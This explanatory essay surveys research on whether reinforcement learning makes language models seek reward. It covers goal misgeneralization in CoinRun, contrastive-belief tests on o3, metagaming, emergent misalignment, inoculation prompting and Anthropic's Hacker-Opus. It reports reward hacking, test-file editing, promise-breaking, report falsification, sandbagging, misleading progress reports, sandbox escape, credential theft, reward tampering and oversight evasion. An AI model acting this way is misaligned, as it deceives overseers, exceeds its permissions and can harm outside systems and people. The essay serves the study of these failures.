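Turner's answer assumes that the motives always earn the same reward, and imperfect grading breaks this tie. Suppose a single weight sets the probability p that a network tries to please the grader instead of doing the task. Both approaches score 1 on 99 training tasks out of 100. On the remaining task, the grader wrongly rejects good work and accepts a trick, so pleasing the grader scores 1 and doing the task scores 0. The average difference is 0.01, and with a learning rate of 1 the average policy-gradient update changes the weight by

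0.01 × p(1 − p)

p reaches 50% after about 1,300 average updates if it starts at 10%, and after about 101,000 if it starts at 0.1%. If p is 0, or if the grader makes no mistakes, training never favours pleasing the grader. Each side is therefore right about one factor in the update. Selection supplies the advantage of 0.01, but the effect of that advantage depends on how often the network already acts on the motive, which is why Turner's concession about language models matters.

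Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) extends the argument from selection. An AI's fitness here is the influence its present motives will have on its behaviour after training, when people use it. A fitness-seeker wants this influence or something that leads to it almost directly, such as reward. *Fitness-Seekers* considers such motives plausible because they are simple and because training may strengthen motives that apply to every task. A schemer, which performs well in training only to gain power for some later purpose, needs an extra reasoning step that training may never use. A collection of narrower habits could score just as well as either, so the paper does not claim that fitness-seekers are certain to appear.

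It distinguishes several things that a fitness-seeker might want, including reward on the current episode and a high return on its current action. The second is a possible motive because G in the policy-gradient update is the return that follows each action. If a language model gets a single reward at the end and there is no discounting, every action has the same return, so the two motives produce the same behaviour. They can differ if developers add a separate score for each action. An agent that cares only about its current action may find it harder to cooperate with its own later actions in a takeover, though Redwood Research has little confidence in this obstacle.

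A third possibility is that the agent wants influence itself, even at the expense of reward. Some training algorithms could favour this over wanting return because they limit how much one update can change an action's probability, often to about 20%. Beyond that limit, extra return brings no extra reinforcement, so an agent that took large risks for an enormous return would lose influence to one that did not. Redwood Research notes that training might instead favour an agent that values return only up to a limit, so a bound in the training algorithm could lead to a bound in what the agent wants.

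### What the accounts predict

Redwood Research proposes an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated system. The table compares how three kinds of agent should behave in this test and in two other situations. The first two columns follow Redwood Research's account, and the last describes an agent with the kind of goal Turner expects.

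| Situation | Wants reward on this episode | Wants influence after training | Wants the task done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest test | Sets its reward to the maximum | Behaves well, to avoid replacement | Has no use for the reward |
| A useful task that it knows will earn no reward | Has no reason to do it | Does it if this helps to keep it in use | Does it |
| Checking the work of a misbehaving copy of itself | Reports the copy if reporting earns reward | May stay silent if a report could end its own use | Reports the copy if this serves the task |

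The honest test can therefore expose an agent that wants reward, but passing it does not show that an agent wants to do the task. An agent that wants reward may pass if it suspects the developers will interrupt it and penalise the attempt. Outside training, it might behave as though every task could still be a training task, or it might act on other motives once it was confident that nobody was scoring it.

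Redwood Research is mainly concerned with what happens after an agent fails a test. If developers keep training the agent until it passes, they may remove its desire for reward, or they may instead teach it to distrust offers like the one in the test or to want influence. Turner's account makes another outcome more likely, in which penalising a rare attempt to seize reward mostly discourages that kind of action and leaves the agent's task-related goals in place. Developers would need tests that were not used in training to tell these outcomes apart.

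Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimiser. He thinks developers could try to create one deliberately by prompting a language model to complete tasks in order to maximise a numerical reward, then training it on the results. Such a system would show that training can produce the motive, but not that it does so when nobody intends it.

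## Evidence from language models trained by reinforcement learning

Reward hacking alone does not show that a language model is seeking reward, since, as Turner points out, different motives can produce the same hack. A reward-seeking model chooses actions because of its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's answers, usually a program or another model. Reward-seeking does not imply reward hacking either, because a reward-seeking model will do honest work if only honest work earns reward. The table gives four explanations for a model's misconduct after reinforcement learning and the behaviour each predicts.

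| Explanation | If the model learns that its grader wants something else | If nothing suggests a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is a goal | Its behaviour changes to match | It looks for a grader, or acts on other motives |
| Signs of grading are a cue to please the grader | Its behaviour changes to match, in settings like those of training | It acts on other motives |
| It has learned habits | Its behaviour stays the same | The habits persist wherever they fit |
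| It plays the role of an AI that misbehaves | Its behaviour changes only if the news alters the role | It stays in character |

### The agent that ran past the coin

Reinforcement learning can also produce a goal that is neither the intended one nor reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Only the coin gave reward, worth 10, and during training it was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. An agent that wanted coins would have collected it, as would an agent that wanted reward and knew that the coin provided it.

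This failure is hard to see in the raw scores, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference.

The policy and the critic, which estimates values during training, had learned different proxies from the same reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when they made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through on all 114 occasions that it got that far, so "reach the wall" does not quite describe what it had learned.

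More varied training largely solves the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. These changes work because running right no longer always earns the reward. Varied training would not necessarily remove reward-seeking, since a model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards scores well however varied the tasks are.

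The CoinRun network had also never been trained on text about reward, unlike the language models that led Turner to revise his view. The experiment shows that training on reward does not always produce a desire for reward, but it provides little evidence about how often language models acquire one.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research changed models' beliefs about their graders and measured whether the models' behaviour changed accordingly. Simply stating the grader's preference in a prompt was unreliable, because models often recognised this as a test. One model chose the user's preference over the grader's, reasoning that graders would reward that choice.

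They therefore trained models on synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as if the desired belief were true. The roughly 4,600 documents for each belief described what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, so a model could not learn the response by imitation.

Teaching a model a single belief would still leave the result ambiguous. Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, to ordinary loops. If it starts writing comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In an early trial, a model that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, and started using comprehensions.

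Højmark and colleagues solved this by making two copies of each model. Copy 1 learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, while copy 2 learns the reverse. The grader gap is

(share of copy 1's answers with comprehensions) − (share of copy 2's answers with comprehensions)

If the shares are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sides with users has a negative gap, and a model that writes the same code whatever it believes has a gap of 0. Because a share near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction, the researchers also measure the gap in log-odds, replacing each share p with ln[p/(1 − p)]. A rise from 50% to 73% then counts about as much as a rise from 95% to 98%.

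They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for ability, without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between the other three authorities changed comparatively little, so the later model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The increase in the grader gap was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but the evidence was mixed on two of the other main sets of tasks.

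The promise task also measured honesty. The model needs a restricted editing tool to finish its work, but can get the necessary rights only by promising a supervisor not to use that tool. The researchers taught some copies that the grader rewards finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught others the reverse. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint writes "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" and then breaks its promise.

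The late checkpoint had broken promises at about the same rate before it was trained on the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do this. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. Developers who tested it only while it believed this would have seen a mostly honest model without knowing that the honesty depended on the grader. In another test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

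To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please one authority. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. On the three other sets of tasks, it wrongly identified the grader, by a small margin, as the authority for the version trained to please users. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and the user-pleasing version had learned its new preference least firmly.

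A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack. Their training rewarded any program that passed the tests, and both models had learned to edit the test files, which the synthetic documents never mentioned doing. The table compares these models' grader gaps with those of the unmodified models and also shows the results from the promise task.

| Comparison | Gap before, in points | Gap after, in points |
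|---|---|---|
| o3 breaking a promise, early and late in training | 16 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-120b using comprehensions, before and after learning to hack | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 using comprehensions, before and after learning to hack | 2 | 15 |

Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b took to reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5, which fits the larger change in its gap.

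These results are strong evidence that habit alone does not explain the behavior. A habit of editing test files gives a model no reason to switch from loops to comprehensions when it reads that a grader prefers them. The results do not show whether the model wants reward or is responding to a cue that makes it please graders in coding tasks. They also do not show whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining, because the researchers' definition of reward-seeking includes both.

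The size of any one gap is less informative than the change between models. Any differences in how persuasive the documents are cannot explain why the same documents had more effect later in training. A gap of 0 would be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to revise the documents and the training method many times, and models often failed to recall the new beliefs during complex tasks. The evidence for an increase during ordinary training comes from a single run.

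### What models write about their graders

The same run of o3 had already attracted attention for what the model wrote while reasoning. In a 2026 post for OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge that a player has but their character doesn't. A model is metagaming if it reasons about whether hidden tests will catch a trick, but not if it looks for bugs because the user wants working code.

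During this training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense increased in both kinds of test. It also became more common in a task where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

Metagaming did not reliably indicate misconduct. In one test, the model reasoned about a growing range of things that might earn reward, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it began. The table shows that the effects of later training, including safety training, varied widely across tests.

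| Test | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, in the released o3 | Misconduct, before | Misconduct, in the released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately doing badly on questions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible programming task. The large fall in the log test could mean that the model learned to act well for good reasons, or that it stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning shows that a model can mention a behavior less often without doing it less often.

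Researchers can sometimes look inside the network for thoughts about the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This result is better evidence than a transcript that such thoughts affect the model's behaviour, but it does not show whether the model values reward for its own sake.

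Metagaming seems rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two figures come from different models and are not comparable.

A critic objects that the boundary of "the story" exists only in the experimenter's mind. A model receives text and must infer who wrote it and why. If the text looks like a test, recognising this is ordinary good reasoning, and an experimenter who is surprised by it has failed to say what the model should ignore. Schoen replied that the concept is loose but some cases are clear, such as a model that decides not to cheat because a monitor nobody mentioned might catch it. The original post also states that metagaming does no harm in itself. The objection makes the percentages harder to interpret, since they include some sensible inferences,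 but it does not explain why a model would act on what the grader rewards instead of what the user asks for.

A simple test shows o3 doing this. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. The late checkpoint of o3 answers 4. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes many variations on this test. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. It followed the hint when the label was "reward", "score" or "grade", but not when it was "cost" or "loss", so it was not just copying any conspicuous hint. It still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt said this would be misaligned. When the prompt warned that a person would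 review its reasoning, that reasoning sometimes dismissed the warning as a bluff.

### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on programming tasks can lead a model to misbehave in tests unrelated to programming. They first gave a model information about ways to pass programming tests without solving the problem, in its prompt or in synthetic documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where those tricks worked. Training on the documents alone did not cause the unrelated misbehavior. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe this experiment and their attempt to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute.

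Habit does not easily explain this result, because a trick for passing tests is of no use in an unrelated conversation. A desire for reward would explain it only if the model expects misconduct to earn reward there too. A change of role explains it more easily, because a model that repeatedly does something it regards as wrong may come to act as a bad character in general.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence that misconduct spreads partly because of what cheating implies about the model. They used inoculation prompting, which the spillway experimenters also tried. An instruction during training states that hacking is allowed, so the same cheating earns the same reward but no longer implies that the model is defying anyone. This greatly reduced the spread of misconduct. If reward alone had caused the spread, changing the instruction should have made little difference.

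Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with four open models. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the tricks, and two did so when the information came only from documents. The cheating spread to other misconduct much less consistently. The two models that learned to cheat from documents misbehaved in about 6% to 13% of cases on average. Most of this misconduct came from one test, in which a model could frame a colleague, and one model did so 65% of the time. In two of the four models, misconduct rose after training on the documents but before any reinforcement learning, which makes it harder to attribute the misconduct to the cheating. Inoculation also gave less clear results than in Anthropic's experiment.

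The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference. Their tasks had only three tricks, so a model could memorise each one without learning a general lesson about cheating. Open models may also associate cheating less strongly with wrongdoing, or have a weaker sense of their own character. Schoen and Nitishinskaya likewise ran some of the Anthropic team's tests on the late o3 checkpoint and found no misconduct. But successful cheating had been rare throughout that training run, so the result is weak evidence about what happens to a model that cheats often.

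Inoculation may also hide misconduct instead of removing it. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" misbehaved less once that instruction was removed. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that other prompts could bring the misconduct back, even harmless ones such as an instruction to be honest and direct.

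One of their tests used training examples in which the model's answers matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model later called itself Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in the same format. Most models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" rarely or never did so without a system prompt, but they did so almost every time when the instruction was restored. Telling them never to adopt an unexpected character also triggered the behavior in many cases.

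These experiments trained models on fixed examples, not by reinforcement learning. To come closer to Anthropic's method, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When they restored the instruction used in training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Similar or opposite instructions had no visible effect on the model trained on its own answers. Including written reasoning in the training examples also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that a more selective version of inoculation narrows the range of triggers.

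### A model that misbehaves when it sees a grader

In 2026, Anthropic tested what might happen if a developer made little effort to prevent reward hacking. It trained a large model, Hacker-Opus, on 80 environments from its real training that it knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and in simulations it behaved much worse. It broke out of the restricted environment it was supposed to work in, stole credentials, and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, in one case after describing those systems as real. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave dangerous advice about biological weapons to satisfy a grader. In some tests, it tried to evade oversight.

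The model's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score well. When there was no clear grader, or when no misconduct would earn a high reward, it appeared well behaved. Anthropic found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond its current task. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in the simulations.

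This pattern differs from the one MacDiarmid and colleagues found. A model that had become a bad character in general should also have misbehaved without a grader. Habit is also a poor explanation, because the attacks required long sequences of actions adapted to unfamiliar systems. A desire for reward explains why the model made this effort only when there was something to gain. But a cue can also explain this, if signs of a grader make the model pursue a high score by any means.

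The comparison with the starting version shows that the additional training caused the change, but it does not separate the effect of cheating from that of a long period of reinforcement learning. Separating them would require a model that had the same training with the loopholes closed. Golechha and colleagues included such a comparison, and one of their models drifted slightly towards misconduct even when the tricks did not work.

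Some of the simulations copied real incidents in which AI models had attacked outside systems while taking tests. Hacker-Opus makes reward hacking in training a plausible contributor to such incidents but does not establish what caused them. Anthropic investigated incidents involving its own models but could not identify a single root cause. It also reported that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. If misconduct appears mainly when a grader is visible and cheating is rewarded, tests without those features will miss it.

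### Habits, roles, cues and goals

Habit remains a good explanation for some everyday misconduct. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that on very hard tasks, models often present their work misleadingly or make up excuses for stopping early. The critic who objected to metagaming points out that such behaviour barely responds to new information. A model may agree that the user dislikes exaggerated claims of success and then keep making them. If it were trying to satisfy the user, or even a careless judge of the user's satisfaction, this information should have changed what it did. The critic accepts that models can also adapt to their beliefs about a grader, and thinks the two kinds of behaviour occur in different settings.

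The type of training may explain where each occurs. When a program checks only whether tests pass, a model can easily guess what earns reward and exploit it. When a grader uses detailed criteria and the prompts resemble real use, doing what the user wants may be easier than guessing what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task.

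Role-play is harder to rule out, because language models learn about themselves from text. Hu, Wright and colleagues showed in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents discussing Claude's tendency to hack can make a model hack more or less, even without examples to copy. MacDiarmid and colleagues' documents described hacks, so they could have suggested a role as well as a technique. Højmark and colleagues avoided the most direct form of this problem by leaving AI behaviour out of their documents, but their models may still have been acting as they thought an AI in training would act. If so, they were playing the role of a reward-seeker, and a model that plays that role consistently is just as dangerous as one that wants reward.

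To test whether a model has reward as a goal or only responds to signs of grading, researchers could let it choose between a useful task that nobody will score and an easy task with a guaranteed high score. A model with reward as its goal should choose the scored task even when the user prefers the other, whereas a model that only responds to signs of grading has no reason to seek them out. The late o3 checkpoint's habit of searching its surroundings for a grading program is some evidence of a goal, but it did this in tasks that already looked like tests.

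A model that has reward as a goal could still be seeking it as a means to another goal. In the discussion of the odd-and-even test, one commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term plan would not disobey a user so openly for a trivial reward, because developers might retrain it. The reply was that this checkpoint had not yet had safety training, so it had never had a reason to hide such behaviour, and that developers would be unlikely to retrain a model heavily over such a small offence. A model with a long-term plan might therefore take the reward too. Hacker-Opus gives somewhat better evidence that the model sought reward for its own sake, because Anthropic looked for longer-term aims and found none, but a model with such aims would have a reason to hide them in those tests.
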